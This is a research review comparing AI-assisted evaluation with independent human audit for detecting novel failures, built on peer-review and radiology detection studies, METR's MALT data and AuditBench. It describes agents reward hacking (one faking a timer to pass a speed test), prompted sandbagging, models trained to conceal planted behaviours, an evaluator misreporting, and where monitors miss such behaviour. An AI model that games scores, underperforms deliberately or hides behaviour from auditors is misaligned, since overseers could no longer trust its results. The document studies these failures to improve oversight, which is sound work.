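# Comparing AI-assisted evaluation with independent human audit for detecting failures outside the training distribution

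## What is being compared, and what counts as outside the training distribution

AI evaluation tests AI systems for failures, such as wrong answers, dangerous help, cheating on a task, and other behaviour the developer did not intend. It draws on outputs, transcripts of conversations, and traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent wrote and which tools it called. AI evaluators now read much of this material. They are AI systems that examine another system's outputs, transcripts or behaviour and report suspected failures. In AI-assisted evaluation, a person reaches a judgement after seeing an AI evaluator's findings, or uses the evaluator as a tool along the way. In an independent human audit, the experts examining the system see no AI findings and do not answer to its developer.

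Anyone who must approve a system, or vouch for it to others, has to decide whether AI-assisted evaluation can stand in for an independent audit when the feared failure is a new one. For familiar failures, one can run the AI evaluator on past examples and count how many it flags, but a new failure has no past examples. Such a failure is usually called a failure outside the training distribution, meaning that its kind, or the situation in which it occurs, was absent from the data that developers used to train or validate a named system. Much of the confusion about the subject comes from not naming the system.

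An auditor can be independent of the developer and still depend on AI findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. It calls for auditors free from commercial and political influence, with cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles. It also recommends automating audit procedures wherever feasible. A firm with no ties to the developer could meet this standard while reading only the transcripts that a model ranked as suspicious, and its work would still be AI-assisted evaluation.

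### The ways of working

The comparison has three basic arms: an expert working alone, an expert working with an AI evaluator, and an AI evaluator whose flags count as findings without human review.

In AI-assisted evaluation, an auditor can examine the evidence before seeing the AI's findings or consult both together. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied the reading of breast X-rays with a computer aid that marks features worth examining. Studying the films before the marks takes longer than looking at both together, but better protects the reader's judgement from being biased by the marks. Strigini and colleagues doubted that instructions alone would make readers study the films first, since nothing in the clinical set-up necessarily enforces that order. An auditor with the AI evaluator's findings open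 in another window could similarly look at them too early, even if instructed to wait.

A person and an AI system can also contribute to one decision without the person seeing the AI's view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer to deepfakes, the scheme was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But on the cases where the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. Keeping the judgements separate therefore doesn't guarantee better results on the cases that an audit for new failures is meant to find.

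### Counting what an evaluator finds

Suppose an evaluator (a person, an AI system, or both together) examines 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a real failure. These counts are invented.

| | Reported as a failure | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound case | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real failures that the evaluator reports, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it reports as failures, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of reported failures that are real, 40 of 135, or about 30%.

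Precision falls as failures become rarer, even if the evaluator stays the same. With 5 real failures in the 1,000 transcripts, the same detection and false-alarm rates would yield 4 correct reports and about 100 false ones, a precision near 4%. In the kind of screening the X-ray study examined, fewer than 1% of patients have cancer, so the organisers of a trial added many more cancer cases to keep it reasonably short. Precision measured on such an enriched set does not apply to ordinary use. Strigini and colleagues add that the enrichment may also change how the people reading the X-rays behave.

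The table also depends on an agreed definition of a report. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with implanted hidden behaviours, uses a language model as the grader and counts a success only when the auditing agent names something that "strongly implies the true quirk", so vague observations score nothing. A looser rule would raise the detection rate even if the agent found nothing more.

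Whether a failure is real can be just as contestable. The correct answer is known when someone plants a failure deliberately, but a natural failure needs a human verdict, which can be unreliable. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong value. Two annotators, who did not see the automatic labels, then judged from the traces whether each agent had verified its results. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels this unreliable cannot give a trustworthy detection rate for any evaluator.

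### Three distributions, and which of them a failure falls outside

The term "out of distribution" is clearest when researchers control the training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained a model only on defendants aged 25 or over to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Defendants under 25 were therefore out of distribution for the model, and its accuracy on them was about 10% lower. A judge would probably have experience with 22-year-old defendants, so the term has to be defined relative to a particular system. Liu and colleagues also point out that earlier experiments on people working with AI typically split one dataset at random into training and test cases, which makes the two sets similar and the AI look better than it would in practice. The same objection applies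 to any AI evaluator whose validation score comes from a random split of known failures.

Nobody can neatly define what falls outside a large language model's training distribution. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the definition is less clear for language than in other areas of machine learning, partly because a natural model of the distribution of language is hard to define. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in a toy experiment, which trains a model from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no typos and then gives it stories with typos. Auditors of commercial models can rarely do this, so they can usually say only that a failure is probably absent from the training data.

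Three distributions matter when comparing evaluators. The first is the data used to develop the system under test. The second covers the AI evaluator's training data, its prompts, and the cases used to validate it. The third is the expert's experience, which no one has written down and which varies between experts.

Prompts belong on the list because they narrow what an AI evaluator reports, whatever its training data contained. Petri, a widely cited auditing framework, has an auditor model stage conversations with a target model. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes it as a way to test misalignment hypotheses that researchers specify. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each known failure has its own starting instruction for the auditor and its own scoring rubric from 1 to 10. *AuditBench* includes a prompt that tells the investigating agent to find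 a planted quirk and assures it that one exists, which no auditor in the field can know in advance. A language model may overlook a type of failure it read about in training because the prompt directed it to look for something else. Broad training may also let it notice a failure that no rubric names. Finding out which of these happens requires testing the evaluator as configured, including its prompts.

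A jailbreak, a request phrased to get round a model's refusals, can produce a failure that is new only to the system under test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the auditor has to invent a novel framing for a plainly harmful request. If that framing is absent from the target's training data, the target may comply. The evaluator needs no new concept to catch this, because the rubric gives 8 to 10 for concrete, actionable help regardless of the framing, and a safety expert would recognise the failure just as quickly.

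A failure can also be new to the evaluator, as may happen with what Adeniji and colleagues call silent tool-output override. A calculator returns 29 where the correct value is 30, and the agent carries on with 30 without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. The final answer can be right. One automatic detector correctly records that the agent did not use the 29 in later steps, and another correctly records no visible re-check, but neither has a label for the silent replacement. Across eight models, such replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the faults whose outcome the detectors could determine. These detectors are fixed rules, not AI evaluators, and nobody outside the developers knows whether the models encountered faulty calculators in training. The example therefore assumes that the system under test had never encountered a faulty tool and that an AI evaluator's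 prompt contained only the same short list of labels. An engineer who has watched a colleague quietly "correct" an instrument reading would still recognize the pattern, and would know why it matters when the instrument is a laboratory sensor.

A failure is new to an AI evaluator only as of a particular date and prompt version, because people can add rules for the failures they find. In *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, people read the agents' work after each batch of runs and add rules for new failure modes, which takes about one human-day per batch. An audit agent then applies the rubric, which now has 13 items. Adeniji and colleagues likewise revised a detector after a first round of human review, and for one model the number of faults the detector could not decide fell from 56 of 155 to 6 of 155 on the same traces. In both projects, people found the missing categories by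 reading traces. This is suggestive evidence for human audit, but neither project tested whether an AI evaluator with an open-ended brief would have found those categories too.

### Unfamiliar inputs, unfamiliar kinds of failure, and rare triggers

Research on distribution shift distinguishes changes in the inputs from changes in the categories. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, calls these covariate shift and semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with a vision system. Nighttime images of familiar categories are a covariate shift that may degrade the system's performance, while a bicycle is a semantic shift if no bicycles appeared in training.

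An AI evaluator faces unfamiliar inputs when a known failure appears in a new setting, such as an invented citation in a Welsh legal brief when the evaluator was validated on English homework. The evaluator has the right concept but may fail to apply it. The systems under test can also behave differently in the new setting. In experiments by Adeniji and colleagues, three models re-ran a faulty calculation in 41% to 70% of cases on arithmetic problems, but never did so on a chemistry task with the same calculator. An evaluator that inferred from the arithmetic results that these models check their tools would have been wrong about the chemistry task.

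An unfamiliar kind of failure is harder to detect because the evaluator has no category for it. An evaluator that sorts cases into a fixed list must misclassify the new failure or leave it unclassified. Silent override was this kind of failure for the detectors that missed it.

Some behaviour appears only under a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. The behaviour may be of a familiar kind, such as inserting a security hole into code, and easy to recognise but hard to elicit. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, an expert who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while an AI evaluator that tries 30,000 has about a 95% chance. If a study pools rare triggers with unfamiliar kinds of failure, the AI evaluator could therefore seem better at recognising novel failures when it only tried more prompts.

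### The detection identity

Four quantities decide whether assistance helps. Unaided detection, u, is the chance that an expert without AI finds a failure. AI coverage, c, is the share of real failures that the AI evaluator flags. Retention, k, is the chance that an assisted person accepts a correct AI flag. Residual detection, r, is the chance that an assisted person finds a failure the AI evaluator missed. Every real failure is one that the AI evaluator either flagged or missed, so

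assisted detection = c·k + (1 − c)·r

and this is the number to compare with u. Strigini and colleagues wrote the same equation in terms of failures: the probability that the reader fails, given that the machine succeeded or failed, weighted by how often the machine does each. For the equation to hold exactly, k has to cover every flagged failure that ends up in the person's report, including any that the person would have found anyway.

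In an invented example with k = 0.9, r = 0.3 and u = 0.5, the assisted expert keeps 90% of the AI evaluator's correct flags and finds 30% of the failures it missed, while an expert working alone finds 50% of all failures. If the AI evaluator flags 80% of failures (c = 0.8), the assisted detection rate is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. If it flags 20% (c = 0.2), the rate is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, which is lower than the unaided expert's 0.5.

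| AI coverage (c) | AI alone | Expert with AI | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

AI assistance switches from improving detection to reducing it at c = (u − r)/(k − r), which is one third with these numbers. At the top of the table, the AI evaluator alone detects slightly more than the assisted expert, because the expert rejects one correct flag in ten. The table doesn't count false alarms, and filtering them out may be the best reason to keep the expert involved.

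The identity is exact because it only divides up the cases. Holding k, r and u fixed while c falls is a strong assumption. Strigini and colleagues give an example, with made-up but realistic values, in which it leads to a large error. On easy films, their aid flags 93% of cancers, and readers catch 86% of the flagged cancers and 82% of the unflagged ones. On difficult films, the aid flags 59%, and readers catch 60% of the flagged cancers and only 10% of the unflagged ones. Someone who measured k and r on easy films and then lowered only c, to 0.59, would predict a detection rate of 84% on the difficult films, but the actual rate in the example is 40%. People may also change their habits as the machine changes, growing complacent as its misses become rarer or getting better at spotting them with practice.

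Nor does a low r show by itself that the AI evaluator did any damage. Over-reliance means accepting an AI evaluator's output, or its silence, where one's own check would have done better, and experiments do find it: Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, report that misses and false alarms in mammogram reading rise when the computer aid fails. But r can also be low because the failures that an AI evaluator misses are hard for everyone. To tell these apart, split u in the same way as assisted detection. Write u₁ for an unaided expert's chance on the failures that the AI evaluator flags, and u₀ for the chance on those it misses. The gain from assistance is then

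c·(k − u₁) + (1 − c)·(r − u₀)

and over-reliance on the AI evaluator's silence shows up as r below u₀.

This difference can determine whether assistance helps or harms. With k = 0.9 and r = 0.3 as before, an experiment at c = 0.8 could find u = 0.5 in two different situations. Unaided experts might find half of the failures of either sort (u₁ = u₀ = 0.5), in which case the AI evaluator's silence lowers the assisted expert's detection rate by 20 percentage points on the failures it misses. If c then drops to 0.2, assistance does harm, as in the table. Alternatively, u₁ might be 0.55 and u₀ might be 0.3, in which case the silence does not lower detection. If c then drops to 0.2, unaided detection falls to 0.35 while assisted detection is 0.42, so assistance still helps. An experiment that reported only c, k, r and u at high coverage could not distinguish the two situations, though they call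 for opposite decisions about new failures.

The comparison therefore needs measured values for u, c, k and r, preferably from failures that were new to the AI evaluator. The next sections review published studies for these values, starting with u, the share of failures that experts find without AI help.

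## What experts find without AI help

Experts miss failures too, so a comparison between AI-assisted evaluation and human audit is flawed if it treats them as infallible. Estimating u requires material in which someone else already knows where the failures are. Editors of medical journals have created such material by putting mistakes into a manuscript. They then sent it out for review and counted how many of the mistakes the reviewers mentioned.

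### Errors planted in research papers

Godlee and two colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, adds in his editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. The study mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know the authors' names or have to sign their reports, and neither made a difference. One of the five groups received the paper in the usual way, unaware of the study, and the groups did not differ significantly. The low average is therefore unlikely to be due to reviewers making less effort because they knew they were in a study.

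Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the same journal. About 600 reviewers agreed to read three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, a second received a package for self-study, and a third got nothing. In a later analysis of the trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, put the average at 2.58 major errors for the first paper, 2.71 for the second and 3.0 for the third, which is 29% to 33%. Training helped a little:

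| Average number of the nine major errors found | Second paper, 2–3 months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Full-day workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Self-study package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

By the third paper, the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. The later averages also somewhat overstate how many errors reviewers find, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that training may slightly improve error detection.

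These counts probably understate what the reviewers saw, because some reviewers stop once they have found enough errors to justify rejection. In *Peer review not yet sunk*, Greenhalgh and Wells (2015) each replied to an article in which Smith had cited an experiment with eight inserted errors. Greenhalgh had unknowingly been one of the experiment's reviewers. She told the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Stopping early can't explain the whole shortfall, though. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to its groups, compared with over 60% of the reviewers who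 recommended rejection.

Reviewers can also reach the right verdict without finding every error. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the appropriate recommendation for these papers, and 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended it for the second one, having found on average a quarter of its major errors. That might be enough for someone who only has to decide whether to release a system, but a developer who wants to fix the failures needs the full list. None of the test papers was sound, so the trial doesn't show how often the same reviewers would have recommended rejecting a good one.

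The figures are similar or lower for errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial which reported that 260 readers of one clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies, finding about two each.

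In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms, and found that one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another had raised. This is only an indirect estimate of u, because the other reviewer's points aren't quite a fair sample of everything wrong with the paper. Reviewers are more likely to raise obvious problems, which pushes the figure up, while some of their points were mistaken or trivial, which may push it down. Still, the figure is similar to the results of the planted-error trials.

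### Failures the expert was not looking for

Biased randomisation is a textbook error, and the reviewers knew their job was to find errors like it. An auditor may never think to look for a new failure. Psychologists study this problem as inattentional blindness, which *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines as failing to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while focusing on something else.

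Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to find lung nodules in five CT scans. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, that faded in and out over five frames. Twenty radiologists did not report it, so u would be about 0.17. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at the gorilla. Making auditors read every transcript would therefore not eliminate this kind of miss.

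The gorilla was probably harder to see because it was dark and the nodules were bright. Hults and colleagues review laboratory studies in which people who track black shapes and ignore white ones notice an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. If reading works similarly, an auditor searching transcripts for dangerous instructions would be more likely to notice an unfamiliar kind of dangerous instruction than to notice an agent that replaces a calculator's result without saying so. However, applying findings about moving shapes to text is a large extrapolation.

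Hults and colleagues also collect cases in which the overlooked thing, unlike a gorilla in a scan, mattered to the patient. When researchers asked 12 ophthalmologists to look for and rule out a melanoma, 11 missed signs of iron toxicity from a metallic object. Hults and colleagues warn that most medical studies on the subject do not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the misses, because the doctors may have partly expected what they overlooked. The cause matters for preventing such misses, but it does not affect u.

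Experts find much more when they are told what to look for. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading found lesions in 39 of 60 patients (65%). Two radiologists instructed to look for that particular form of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients (93%). Auditors looking for new failures are like the routine readers, because nobody can yet tell them what to look for.

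### Failures that hardly ever occur

A new failure is also likely to be rare when it first appears, so an auditor may see it only after reading hundreds of transcripts without problems. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people become much more likely to miss a target as targets become rarer. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

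Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 breast X-rays, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Their false-alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the usual explanation that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

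Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than rarity, since the laboratory readers knew that no patient depended on them. The X-rays in both settings carried marks from a computer aid, so strictly speaking, 70% and 88% are detection rates for assisted readers.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports a medical search task in which even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. When people do miss rare targets more often, the problem is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce it, including having two people do the same search and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of common targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised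 false alarms.

### Whether expertise helps with the unfamiliar

Supporters of human audit can accept all this and still expect experts to do better than an AI evaluator on new failures, because experts know the context in which people will use a system, care about the consequences, and notice when something is odd. These results allow a test of whether experts have these strengths, but they don't show how an AI evaluator would do on the same failures.

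Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of a study. Unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers deliberately chose papers on medical records and communication, which apply to all areas of health care.

The evidence is mixed on whether experts notice oddities better than novices. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that four of the 24 radiologists and none of the novices saw the gorilla, yet its subtitle is "expertise can increase inattentional blindness". Hults and colleagues give reasons to expect either result. An anomaly may stand out to experts because they know what normal looks like, but novices may spend more time on regions that an expert would skip. In a simulated traffic stop that they describe, 33% of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard,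 against 58% of trainees. I read the two results as suggesting that experience helps when the surprise belongs to the expert's own field, since police officers have learned to fear guns but a gorilla has nothing to do with radiology.

 That would favour an engineer on failures such as the silently replaced calculator result.

Caring about the consequences helps an expert judge how serious a failure is, but only once the expert has noticed it. None of these studies measured that judgement separately from detection.

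Experts may be more likely to have an advantage as a group, because they differ from one another. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of only 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers on another measure, which presumably counts matches more strictly than the one that gave the 25.8% above. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

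How much a panel gains depends on whether its members miss the same failures. Suppose three experts each find 30% of failures. If their misses are independent, together they find 66%. But if each expert independently has a 60% chance of finding any failure in one half and no chance of finding those in the other half, the panel finds only 47%. New failures could easily fall into the half that no one finds, and adding more experts with the same background would not help. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals, whose job might include looking for what the others don't expect.

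### A planning range for u

For one expert who spends a few hours without AI looking for failures in general, 0.25 is a reasonable working value for u, with a range from 0.1 to 0.35. Reviewers achieved roughly the upper end after training.

The lower end allows for errors being rare in a real audit. The planted-error trials were easier because every paper was faulty. Rarity reduced the radiologists' detection rate from 88% to 70%. If auditors lose the same fifth of their detections, a u of 0.30 becomes 0.24. If their odds of detection instead shrink by the same factor as the radiologists' odds, it becomes 0.12. These studies give no basis for choosing between the two, and the gorilla experiment's 0.17 lies between them.

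Failures that experts can describe in advance need a much higher u, perhaps 0.7 to 0.9, judging by the X-ray and brain lesion examples. A comparison should therefore separate these failures from unfamiliar ones and use a different u for each.

The range comes from people reading manuscripts and scans, and auditing an AI system differs in ways that could raise or lower u. An auditor can question the system, change the input and run it again, while a reviewer has only the manuscript, and this could raise u well above 0.35. Time also matters. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent just under two hours on a paper, while an audit may last for weeks.

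There may be far more material than anyone can read. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let AI agents do research for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take months. An expert who reads a tenth of the transcripts and finds 30% of the failures in them has found about 3% of the total. A value of u is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many hours the expert had and what share of the material they read.

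AI assistance more easily improves on independent audit when u is low. Suppose k = 0.9 and assisted experts find only 10% of the failures the AI evaluator misses (r = 0.1). For assistance to match independent audit, the AI evaluator then has to flag 50% of all failures if u is 0.5, 31% if u is 0.35, and 19% if u is 0.25.

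## What AI evaluators find and miss on their own

In published tests, AI evaluators easily exceed the 19% to 50% coverage (c) that the last example required when the failure is cheating that is visible in the transcript and described in their prompt. Coverage drops when the evaluator has to work out what is wrong. Nobody can describe a new failure in a prompt beforehand, so the lower figures matter most here.

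### Misbehaviour that the prompt describes

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides the firmest figures for a known kind of failure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on long software and research tasks, wanted to know whether its AI evaluators caught agents whose behaviour spoiled the results. It collected 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. METR worried most about reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a task or its scoring in a way nobody intended, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability.

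The evaluator is a language model with a prompt that describes one behaviour, such as reward hacking or sandbagging. A script splits each transcript into chunks, repeats the first five messages with every chunk so that the model can see the task, and asks the model for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR estimates that its researchers can handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best evaluators caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

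The reward hacking was mostly natural, with 103 cases in which nobody had told the agent to cheat. With so few cases, sampling error alone is six or seven percentage points either way. METR found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so most of those runs were prompted by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways. Another model then edited the reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". In many of the 1,505 resulting runs, the sandbagging is obvious. METR expects real sandbagging to be subtler and sometimes impossible to detect from a transcript, since a good imitation of a weaker model produces the same kind of transcript as a weaker model.

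Even the natural cases are a selected group, because METR's staff found them through unusual scores, searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and some automatic classification. An agent that cheated without an unusual score or one of these words would probably not be in the dataset as a failure, so the 87% applies only to reward hacking that somebody had already found. METR also estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed benign without review have the wrong label. That would be about 490 runs, more than all the natural cases in the dataset, although many may show only minor behaviours. Capture-recapture methods, which estimate the number of unseen cases from the overlap between searches, can only partly correct for these missed cases.

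The evaluators also missed blatant cases. One agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the computer's clock function so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the true running time, and described the change in a comment as a "performance trick". The evaluator, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote, falsely, that the agent had achieved its speed without "mocking timers", which would have misled anyone who read only that explanation.

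Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test a year later with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a prompt close to METR's. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best evaluators now caught nearly all of the reward hacking but still only around 80% of the sandbagging. One possible reason is that a more capable evaluator gains little when the transcript contains no evidence of sandbagging. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the evaluators, detection of reward hacking hardly changed, because the cheating shows in the code, but detection of sandbagging fell, because some of it appears only in the reasoning.

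The rerun is weak evidence of how well AI evaluators handle unfamiliar material, because METR published 7,179 of the runs in October 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training. Evaluators can also leave material unchecked by refusing the task. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to classify any of the logs, though Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals.

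### What a 5% false-alarm rate means in use

Suppose an AI evaluator reads 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain misbehaviour. If it catches 80% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. About 14% of those 575 flags are correct. The other 20 bad transcripts aren't flagged, so nobody has a reason to open them.

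Checking the flags would take 96 hours at ten minutes each. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8%, with no loss of detection, for half of the flags to be real. Raising the threshold may not achieve this, because METR found that most evaluators rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves few intermediate thresholds.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI evaluators are unsuited to settings where one has to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of this kind can work despite the many false alarms. If the evaluator flags a share F of all transcripts, with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, then

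share of bad transcripts = (F − f)/(d − f)

which in the example gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. The difficulty is that the auditor has to know both error rates precisely. If the true false-alarm rate is 5.5% and not 5%, the same 575 flags imply that only 0.3% of transcripts are bad.

New failures make this worse, because nobody has measured d for them. If the 100 bad transcripts contain an unfamiliar failure that the evaluator detects only 20% of the time, it flags 515 transcripts. An auditor who still assumes that it detects 80% of bad transcripts would then estimate that 0.2% of transcripts are bad, a fifth of the true share.

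### Behaviour that nobody has described to the evaluator

*AuditBench* is closer to the situation of an auditor facing an unknown failure, because its investigator agent is told that a model has a hidden behaviour but not what it is. The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama model to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

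The researchers planted each behaviour in one set of models using 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in another set using 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had displayed it. Many of the trained models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. They trained some only on answers with the confession edited out, and others also on the confessing answers as examples of what to avoid. The second group was harder to audit. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

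The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can write instructions for the target model and hold a conversation with it over several turns. In most set-ups it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if at least one matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times.

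| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that steers the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations staged by Petri | 30.9% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the target writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text that the target continues | 58.0% |

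Each target has one planted behaviour, so these percentages estimate c for failures that nobody has described to the evaluator. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty.

The three best tools have a helper model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, at 34.5% to 35.0%. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never used that tool.

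The investigator's success depended about as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. With the best tool, it identified 87% and 83% of behaviours in the two document-trained groups, which leaves an average of about 31% for the conversation-trained groups.

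That tool suits document-trained models because they may produce text similar to their training documents when given plain text to continue. Natural failures rarely come with 40,000 documents describing them, so 58% is probably too high for them. *AuditBench* does not settle which way of planting a behaviour best resembles what auditors of future models will face. It also notes that behaviours planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

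AI investigators can also miss behaviour that has a rare trigger. One *AuditBench* model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Investigators using chat alone rarely discovered this behaviour. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. Investigators followed that clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A human expert without such a tool would have the same difficulty.

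### Why fixed scenarios and open chat found different things

Petri begins each conversation from a written scenario. *AuditBench* ran Petri's 106 default scenarios three times on each model and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 conversations that a judge model had scored as most concerning or bizarre. Overall, the investigator did slightly worse with these summaries than with chat alone, but it was better at finding some behaviours. With the summaries, it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It identified a habit of withholding information when users might harm animals in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

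The scenarios explain part of the difference. They run for up to 15 turns, which gives a model more chances to give in to a mistaken user. Most also involve high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, where harm to animals seldom comes up. Selecting the most concerning conversations may have removed more evidence, since a judge would probably give a polite refusal about animals a low score.

The investigator also relied too much on the summaries. When it used them, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Over-reliance can therefore reduce detection in a fully automated process.

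The investigators sometimes read the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The summaries described its growing enthusiasm directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the familiar tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator could easily mistake a new failure for a familiar one in the same way.

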